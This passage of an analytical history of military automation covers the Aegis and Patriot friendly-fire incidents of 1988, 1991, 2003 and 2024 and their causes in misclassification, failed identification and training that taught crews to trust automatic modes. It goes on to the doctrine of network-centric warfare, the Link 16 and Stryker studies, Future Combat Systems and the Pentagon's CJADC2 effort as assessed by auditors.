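The disaster had no visible effect on how many Aegis ships the Navy bought. The Navy had already ordered its last Aegis cruisers by July 1988, but it ordered all but the first few *Arleigh Burke* destroyers afterwards. The first of these destroyers entered service in 1991, and more than seventy have now joined the fleet. Japan, Spain, South Korea, Norway and Australia also bought Aegis ships. Fogarty had concluded that the equipment worked as designed, which gave the Navy no reason to buy less of it. Crowe supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the Gulf as the best defence against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles.

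Fogarty did not propose limits on automatic firing either, and he recommended leaving the rules of engagement as they were. People had taken every step towards the shot, so a limit on automation would not have prevented it. Montgomery argues that requiring permission to fire can itself be dangerous. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional scene in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound, about a kilometre every second, sink a destroyer whose Aegis system needs an operator's approval to fire. The crew has less than five seconds after the alarm.

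Aegis ships regularly faced missiles and drones in the Red Sea from late 2023, when Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking shipping. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times by December 2024. On the night of 21 December, the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. One of the escorts, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, then fired at two of the carrier's jets as they returned. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other.

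*Gettysburg* had the latest version of Aegis (American Homefront Project, 2025), but this time the information on the screens was incomplete. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. The jets appeared as "unknown", and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. Seck reports that the crew had wrongly assumed the link and the IFF equipment were working. That assumption is closer to undue confidence in a system than anything the crew of *Vincennes* did.

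The Navy spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident. Its other findings resembled those of 1988. It blamed too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody had challenged the captain's understanding of the situation firmly enough. When an officer on *Vincennes* jumped up and suggested that the aircraft was commercial, Rogers had acknowledged him by raising a hand.

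## Patriot and its failures in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Like Aegis, it has a setting in which the computer fires unless a person stops it. Crews first used that setting in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. During that war, a software error left one battery unable to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

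### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

The Army drew up the concept for Patriot in 1961 to replace the fixed sites of two older anti-aircraft missiles, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The first units received the system in January 1984. Those 23 years are not comparable with the figures for SAGE or NTDS, because they start from a concept and the other figures start from a working demonstration.

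The Army originally wanted Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A battery would move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Iraq's Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, and the batteries sent to stop them stayed in one place to guard cities, ports and airfields.

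Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against Soviet nuclear missiles. Once somebody authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle automatically, at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Early studies in which he took part suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot, its guidance to crews was not to use the mode.

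### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. Up to six batteries usually form a battalion, whose own control centre coordinates them. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the computer bases this classification on the object's speed, trajectory, altitude and any reply to an IFF signal.

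The computer's label for a track determines which rules apply. A Patriot commander told FlightGlobal that his crews could not fire at an unknown aircraft in an agreed safe corridor, even if its IFF was not working. But in 2003 a crew could fire in self-defence at a track that the computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery launches by itself unless an operator stops it, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents any launch until somebody returns them to ready. By the definitions used earlier, semi-automatic mode counts as recommendation and automatic mode as delegation. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement.

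Patriot crews have very little time to decide whether to fire. The crew that shot down the British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), who travelled with a Patriot battalion as a reporter for a Dallas television station, describes Iraqi missiles that flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or roughly 60 kilometres a minute. An operator could check whether a track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but this took time because it meant selecting the track with a joystick and opening a separate page of data.

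### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

To follow a missile, the computer predicted where it would be at the next radar detection and searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count into seconds. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits. The figures in GAO's report imply that each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short, which adds up to about a third of a second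 over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, Patriot's range gate had shifted by 50 per cent and the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances for the shift imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, and the radar would still have searched the wrong place.

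The Army had known about the fault for two weeks. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders refused to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so the office could have calculated the 20-hour limit by multiplication. Nobody did the calculation, because officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch.

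The office corrected the software anyway and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, argues that the Army did not prioritize the correction, and blames a disconnect between Patriot's users and its software developers. The evidence supports the second point better. The office released the correction in only five days, and Army officials told GAO that delivery took another ten because transport had to be arranged in wartime. But the office didn't know how crews were using the system, and its message of 21 February could have prevented the failure by stating how many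 hours the system could safely run.

Patriot crews had depended on the computer against ballistic missiles from the start, because they had no older method to keep practicing. Alpha Battery's failure was not automation bias, since the crew had not ignored a warning on their screens or overruled the machine.

### After the Gulf War

The war made the Army more confident in the automatic mode. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed, and Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery had shot down a friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the mode, but it had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

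Patriot performed better against ballistic missiles in 2003 than in 1991. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. The friendly-fire incidents happened in the same few weeks.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery.

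The RAF's board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq had a much narrower range of weapons. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent.

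The Patriot crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The board thought that the Tornado's IFF set had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so the aircrew had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They fired within the rules, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

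US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the failed IFF set for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board listed the IFF failure as one of eight contributory factors. Others included the rules of engagement, crew training and the route planners had given returning aircraft. The board's account is more convincing, because the IFF failure only left the aircraft unidentified. Patriot classified it as a missile because the system's criteria for missiles were broad.

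### The F-16

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. Patriot radars had already locked onto other allied aircraft. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account of pilots who had to manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft for help to get a Patriot to break its lock.

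This time the pilot made the potentially fatal mistake, taking a friendly battery for an Iraqi one. IFF could not have corrected him because it identifies aircraft to people on the ground, not ground batteries to pilots.

It is less clear what the battery's crew were doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, who was at the battery, recalling a white flash that everyone took for a mortar attack. The mortar fire that StrategyPage describes may therefore have been the F-16's missile.

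Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported at the time that Central Command had opened an investigation to find procedural changes that would protect both pilots and Patriot crews. Later official summaries attribute the strike to the pilot's belief that the battery was hostile, and contain little about why its radar had locked on.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's control centre, which agreed. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same jet, also took it for a missile, and calculated that it was heading for the battery itself. Two Patriot missiles were then fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed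 Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident".

That confidence was probably misplaced, because the reports may not have been independent. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report repeated the first battery's error. In Hawley's account, the Patriot flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft. A working IFF set on the jet might not have helped, since the Patriot was fired at the false track and not at the jet.

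Central Command found that the control centre had ordered the launch, but according to Hawley, an officer there said only "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the battery should prepare. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so returning the launchers to ready was enough to fire them. The officer had either forgotten this or never known it. Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed sources, gives much the same sequence of events. This account fits the way the system works, and an official summary could easily have described an order to get ready as an order to launch.

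The two accounts also differ on the consequences for that officer. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The crew that appeared to be under attack had no time to look at the speed data before it fired. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the second F/A-18 begin to appear on its screens as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time, and Riggs's sources say they held fire to study the data despite orders to launch. The next day, the battery that had fired saw fifteen missiles at once and lost contact with its headquarters. It had authority to shoot, but its officers did not fire because they no longer trusted the system.

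### Training crews to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, identified three weaknesses behind the incidents. The encrypted IFF mode worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

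That war involved 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The actual proportion among the shots was fairly close to this. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* gives three in 12, but that includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at. The panel concluded that operators needed more control over the battery, and new software, displays and training to support that control.

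In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* quotes Vane's diagnosis of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley argues that the lack of vigilance is mostly not the crew's fault. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and when one occurs, they need time to understand the situation before they can intervene. They also need to know the system better than a crew that operates it by hand, so automation often increases the need for training.

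Before 2003, the Army trained Patriot crews to qualify for the duty roster and relied on what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require of the operator.

He had predicted trouble in 1992, which gives him a reason to see the incidents as proof that he was right. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Whether better training would have helped much is less clear. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much in the time they had, and puts more blame on the way the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the main contractor, wrote the software to fixed requirements, and users got to test it only when changes had become too expensive. Hawley makes the same complaint.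 He recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

Hawley calls the incidents "normal accidents", meaning failures that become inevitable when a system's parts interact in too many unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* accepts that description at most for the false tracks behind the F/A-18 incident, and points out that people already knew about most of the other faults. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen even the false tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Riggs was in a control centre there when a Raytheon employee ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18.

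The evidence from the two shootings suggests that more time would have helped more than extra experience. With more time, the Tornado's label would probably have changed, and the battery to the south held its fire because it had time to look. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insists on checking every shot.

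The U.S. Army's public reply, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), called the system successful and expressed regret for the deaths. It listed satellite radios for battalion control centres, better identification software and revised procedures. It also said that operators already received extensive and highly realistic training, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of the RAF board and the Army's own inquiry.

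### Tighter rules, more buyers

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order was never tested against one. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots in 2017. The Army had delegated firing to the computer in 1991 because Scuds were too fast for people, but it lost much of that freedom within two weeks in 2003, with no change in equipment.

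Training changed less. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

Countries kept buying Patriot despite these failures, although, as with Aegis, friendly fire changed how crews used it. CSIS counts 18 countries that operate the system, and Poland, Romania and Sweden all ordered it more than a decade after the 2003 shootdowns. Buyers had few other ways to stop a ballistic missile, and Patriot's record against Iraq's missiles in 2003 probably influenced them more than the loss of the two aircraft. The number of buyers shows how many countries have access to Patriot, but not how many of them let the computer fire automatically.

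On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es while under attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew ejected safely, and there is no sign so far that automation contributed to the mistake. The incident at first seemed similar to the Patriot cases, as CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and rumour blamed a ground-based system. But The War Zone relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired, which would make the mistake a pilot's, and notes that the damage to one of the jets fits that account.

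*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 in the region on 4 December and that the military is still investigating. The loss of the Tornado more closely resembles a 2024 incident in which the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet. Neither the Patriot crew nor the cruiser's crew had a working data link, and each got no usable IFF reply from a friendly aircraft and mistook it for an incoming missile.

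## Network-centric warfare, from the 1998 doctrine to today's joint networks

Network-centric warfare is an American military doctrine. Its supporters claim that forces linked by a data network will share one picture of the battle, coordinate themselves and act faster than an enemy can respond. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser to the Joint Staff, set out the doctrine in January 1998 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. SAGE, NTDS, Aegis and Patriot were built mainly for air defence, but the doctrine covered every kind of force. The United States has since put some of the systems for it into service quickly, such as a device that shows friendly vehicles on a map. But it cancelled one of the two largest projects meant to join these systems together and has yet to finish the other.

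### The claim

Cebrowski and Garstka took much of their argument from business. Wal-Mart's tills sent details of each sale directly to its suppliers, who could restock a shelf without waiting for head office to notice that it was empty. In a traditional military operation, a commander makes a plan, issues orders and waits until every unit is in place before starting the next move, so units lose fighting time. If each unit could see the others and the enemy, it could act immediately, within the commander's general intention. Supporters call this self-synchronisation. Cebrowski told GCN (1998), a trade newspaper, that operations as complex as a battle are "best organized from the bottom up".

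*Speed of command* is the other main term. One supporter's article, *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, defines it as "the conversion of a superior information position to action". In the strongest version of the doctrine, the linked force acts so quickly that the enemy runs out of options and gives up.

The Pentagon presented the doctrine to Congress in 2001 as a chain of four steps, which the military electronics association AFCEA has summarised. Networking improves information sharing. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same picture. That shared picture lets units coordinate themselves and commanders decide faster. Together, these changes greatly increase the force's effectiveness. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for self-coordination.

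### Supporters and critics

Cebrowski had been a Navy director for space, information warfare, command and control, and by 1998 he was president of the Naval War College. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, Garstka advised the Joint Staff directorate responsible for command and communications systems. The standard account of the doctrine is *Network Centric Warfare* by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, published by a Pentagon research programme on command and control. In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation and chose Cebrowski to run it. The office could publish and pay for studies, but the Army, Navy and Air Force paid for the radios, satellites and vehicles, so the doctrine never had its own budget. In the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski called recent progress in Afghanistan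 and Iraq "most encouraging".

The business analogy drew the first objections. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, attacked the use of business studies to show that information systems would dominate war. Unlike a retailer, which closes its shops if it keeps losing money, an enemy who keeps losing battles may go on fighting, or fight in a way the network cannot detect. Thomas Barnett, a researcher at Cebrowski's college, listed seven "deadly sins" of the doctrine in *Proceedings* in January 1999. He warned that speed of command could push American forces into firing before they understood the situation, and that a common operating picture could overload commanders with information, both problems that the crew of *Vincennes* had already had in 1988.

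The month before, the college had also published *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, in which Kamradt and MacDonald (1998) questioned both speed of command and the assumption of superior information. MacDonald was a British naval officer, and Britain would have to fight alongside American forces whether or not its ships could connect to their network.

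### Fighter pilots with and without Link 16

The best evidence for the doctrine comes from a trial that the US Air Force ran in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. It tested Link 16, a radio data link that shows a pilot the aircraft that other friendly radars have detected. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties during normal training, in fights ranging from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen. Some F-15s had Link 16 and voice radio, and others had only voice radio. In every fight, a radar aircraft, the AWACS, directed the F-15s, and the opposing side had only voice radio.

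| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft destroyed per F-15 lost, day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Enemy aircraft destroyed per F-15 lost, night | 3.62 | 9.40 |
| F-15s lost per 100 enemy aircraft destroyed, day | 32 | 12 |
| F-15s lost per 100 enemy aircraft destroyed, night | 28 | 11 |

RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) tried to explain the large improvement in the Air Force's figures by working through a fight between four F-15s and four opponents. A controller can read out about three aircraft positions over the radio every ten seconds. RAND assumed that a position more than ten seconds old is useless in a fast fight, since a jet flying at 600 miles an hour moves more than a mile and a half in that time. Reading out four enemy positions takes about 13 seconds, so the first is out of date before the controller finishes. Reading out sixteen would take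 almost a minute. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each long enough to describe one aircraft, and everyone on the network receives all of them.

Pilots told RAND that before Link 16 they spent much of their time listening to the radio and working out where everybody was. With Link 16 they could see everyone's position on a screen and use that time to choose targets. They said the second pilot in each pair, who normally guards the leader, could attack too, because neither had to worry as much about an unseen opponent. One F-15 could also chase an enemy towards others that were waiting with their radars off. RAND counts this ambush as self-synchronisation, and it is the clearest example in the study.

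The kill ratios are strong evidence that the link helped, because there were so many sorties and the other conditions were similar. RAND's explanation of them is weaker. Its researchers formally interviewed two pilots, one of them a key participant in the trial, and discussed the findings with four more. The researchers had no record of the pilots' decisions in the air. They scored the linked pilots' decisions at 1.0 and the others' at 0.2, based on whether each group had enough information to use the new tactics, so they assumed that better information led to better decisions. RAND says the study validated the doctrine's overall conclusions for this kind of combat but did not prove conclusively that the linked pilots made better decisions.

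The Office of Force Transformation paid for the study, and Garstka was its project monitor. He had helped write both the doctrine and the book that cited the trial as "compelling evidence" for it. These ties are a reason for caution about how far the Air Force's figures apply, though not for doubting the figures themselves. The RAND scenario had only nine aircraft, including the AWACS, and none were neutral. An opponent with its own data link would also have reduced the advantage.

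### The Stryker brigades

A companion RAND study applied the same method to the Army's first Stryker brigade, which had a full set of digital maps and radios. In practice attacks on a mock town at Fort Polk, Louisiana, light infantry brigades typically lost about ten soldiers for each enemy casualty, while the Stryker brigade lost about one. But the Stryker brigade also had some 300 wheeled armoured vehicles, more infantry and its own reconnaissance squadron. Armour alone would save many lives in street fighting, so the exercise could not show how much of the difference came from the network.

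RAND then looked for the same effect in a real war. *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) compares three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005: the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital communications, and two Stryker brigades. This comparison has the advantage of a real enemy, but it is harder to interpret because the 101st was a division, several times the size of a brigade, and the insurgency grew much stronger after it left. The second Stryker brigade could also learn from the first.

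The Army's own study of lessons from Iraq was more critical. According to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), Army analysts found that the command systems in the first brigade's vehicles were slow, overheated, had trouble exchanging data, and were hard to keep in repair. Before the brigade left for Iraq, an exercise in California had shown that its computers produced far more data than its battalions' radios could carry. The Army assembled a satellite link from commercial parts and delivered it in 90 days, according to Brewin's *Satellite broadband is Stryker MVP* (2005). The link was not part of the original design, but the analysts called it the brigade's most valuable broadband system.

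### Blue Force Tracker

The best-known tool of the 2003 invasion of Iraq was Blue Force Tracker, a computer, satellite-navigation receiver and satellite radio that fitted into a vehicle or helicopter. It automatically reported its own position and showed every other equipped vehicle as a blue symbol on a map. Crews could also send each other short messages and mark enemy positions. Because someone had to enter those positions by hand, the map showed friendly forces much better than enemy ones.

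The Army had tried an earlier version in a large exercise in California in 1997. It sent data by ground radio, which hills could block and a fast advance could outrun. By early 2003 the Army had given that version mainly to one division, the 4th Infantry, which missed the invasion because Turkey would not let it through. Only small numbers of the satellite version were in use, in the Balkans and Afghanistan. In the months before the invasion, the Army fitted roughly 1,200 sets across American and British forces, enough for a small fraction of their vehicles. Most went to commanders. The Army and Marines kept buying sets throughout the war and had tens of thousands by the end of the decade.

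In 2003, about six years after the first large trial, many units had access to Blue Force Tracker and some used it regularly. A company with one or two sets still had to find the rest of its vehicles by voice radio and paper map. Not all of the invasion force shared one picture of the battlefield. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado that March, for example, was cut off from it.

Most of the official studies of the invasion's networks came from people close to the programme. The Office of Force Transformation funded *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, in which Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues examined the US Army's V Corps and 3rd Infantry Division. Staff of the Blue Force Tracker project office took part in the final peer review of the *NCO Case Study* of American and British operations, as did two retired colonels from the Army War College, which had managed the other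 study. These people knew the equipment well, but they also had reasons to want it to succeed. The Army and Marines kept buying Blue Force Tracker for years after the invasion, which is stronger evidence that soldiers valued it.

### Future Combat Systems

With Future Combat Systems, the Army tried to build a complete new force around the doctrine. The programme grew out of plans the Army's chief of staff announced in 1999. It was to combine new armoured vehicles, robots, drones, sensors and missiles, joined by one wireless network. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) describes the command network as the element that held the programme together. The Army's slogan was "see first, understand first, act first", and its plans included automated mission planning.

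The new vehicles were also meant to replace the M1 Abrams tank and to be light enough to be flown to a crisis. They would have much thinner armour than the M1, because the network was supposed to show their crews where the enemy was, so that they could avoid or destroy him from a distance. The crews' safety depended on the network, whereas a commander whose Blue Force Tracker failed still had the protection of an ordinary vehicle.

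The Army estimated the total cost at about $92 billion in 2003 and about $160 billion in 2006. The first complete brigade was due in about 2010, but that date moved to about 2015. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced he was cancelling the vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the programme in June, by which time the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. The Army kept some of the sensors, robots and radios for other projects, but most of these did not last long either.

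Reynolds cites a 2012 assessment in which RAND blamed, among other things, overly aggressive timelines and goals that kept changing. RAND also found that the network had difficulty automatically combining sensor reports into a common operating picture, which undermined what RAND called "a key operational linchpin". Staff in the British filter room and the NTDS programmers had faced the same task with aircraft. It is harder on land, where a vehicle can stop behind a building, switch off its engine, or look like a civilian truck.

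The war in Iraq also weakened the case for the vehicles. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in far heavier vehicles, and a map could not show a buried bomb until somebody had found it. Gates said the design did not reflect this experience. The programme would have faced that objection even if it had been on time and affordable, so bad management does not fully explain its failure.

Army tests had gone better. Officials told Congress that trials had shown "increased soldier awareness and battlefield understanding". But those trials covered only the early steps of the doctrine's chain, used a small part of the equipment, and gave little idea of what equipping a brigade would take.

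### CJADC2 and its auditors

Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued a wider version of the same idea under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the different US services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. For example, a Navy ship might detect a target, software would analyse the data, and an Army missile battery would strike. The Pentagon's strategy lists three activities, "sense, make sense, and act", and Reynolds notes that these closely resemble the Army's old slogan.

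AI is the main addition to the argument. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, compared staffs that still plan with slides and radio calls to the cavalry of 1914 charging machine guns. He said in remarks reported by Breaking Defense that a unit that did not use data in its decisions would be "the weakest link in the Joint Force". Senior officers have rarely disputed the aim, and General John Murray told Congress in 2020 that "nobody is arguing with the concept".

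Auditors had more trouble finding out what the Pentagon was building. Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (January 2023) reported that the Air Force had improved its planning but delivered no capabilities. At about the same time, GAO found that the Pentagon had not yet defined which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or which new ones it needed, and was still in the early stages of working out the scope, cost and schedule.

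In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced that CJADC2 had reached "minimum viable capability", according to GovCon Wire's *3 Progress Areas as DOD’s CJADC2 Enters 2025*. The phrase comes from the software industry, where it means the smallest version that is of some use to a customer. Starting a software project with such a version is reasonable, but the term does not indicate how much work remains.

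In April 2025, six years after the effort began, another GAO report found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment across the department or measure progress. Each service was building its own parts largely in isolation. Regional commands, including the Pacific command, told the auditors that they lacked guidance on which projects to put first. Stars and Stripes (2025) quotes GAO's warning that this approach would probably deliver results slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the auditors also found duplicated work, restrictive rules on sharing data and little awareness of what other experiments had learned. The Pentagon mostly agreed with GAO's recommendations.

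The department did have an implementation plan with five lines of effort, one of them on sharing information with allies, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). The plan set out kinds of work, but GAO wanted a way to tell whether that work was bringing the services closer to a common system.

In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to consider a single CJADC2 programme office, partly to house the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon now treats Maven, an AI targeting platform, as central to CJADC2. An office with its own budget would answer some of GAO's criticism, but only if it could also tell the services what to build.

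The Army is developing its own network, Next Generation Command and Control, with new radios, computing equipment, shared data and applications. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, found that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the system each year and no estimate of its full life-cycle cost. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs up to fiscal year 2026. If it meets its target, the last of these units will have the network 13 years after the Pentagon began CJADC2.

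The same audit was more favourable about how the Army develops the system. Soldiers try out each version in frequent exercises, and the Army changes the design in response. DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials replied that the schedule now named units by year and that a cost estimate was being checked. The officials' projections assume full funding. The Army had just tested the system in the Mojave Desert, where commanders called it a success but admitted that the heat had affected the hardware, as it had in the first Stryker vehicles in Iraq. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, warned that later units would have less time to learn it than the two divisions that tested it.

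### Why the tools spread and the architectures did not

Blue Force Tracker and the Stryker brigade's satellite link met a need that soldiers already had, and each was useful before every unit had one. A commander with a tracker could find the other commanders who had one, even if their drivers did not. CJADC2, by contrast, would bring most of its benefit only once a Navy sensor can pass a target to an Army launcher. Both services must first use compatible data and agree on who may see that data and who can order the shot. The Navy gains little by changing its systems before the Army does.

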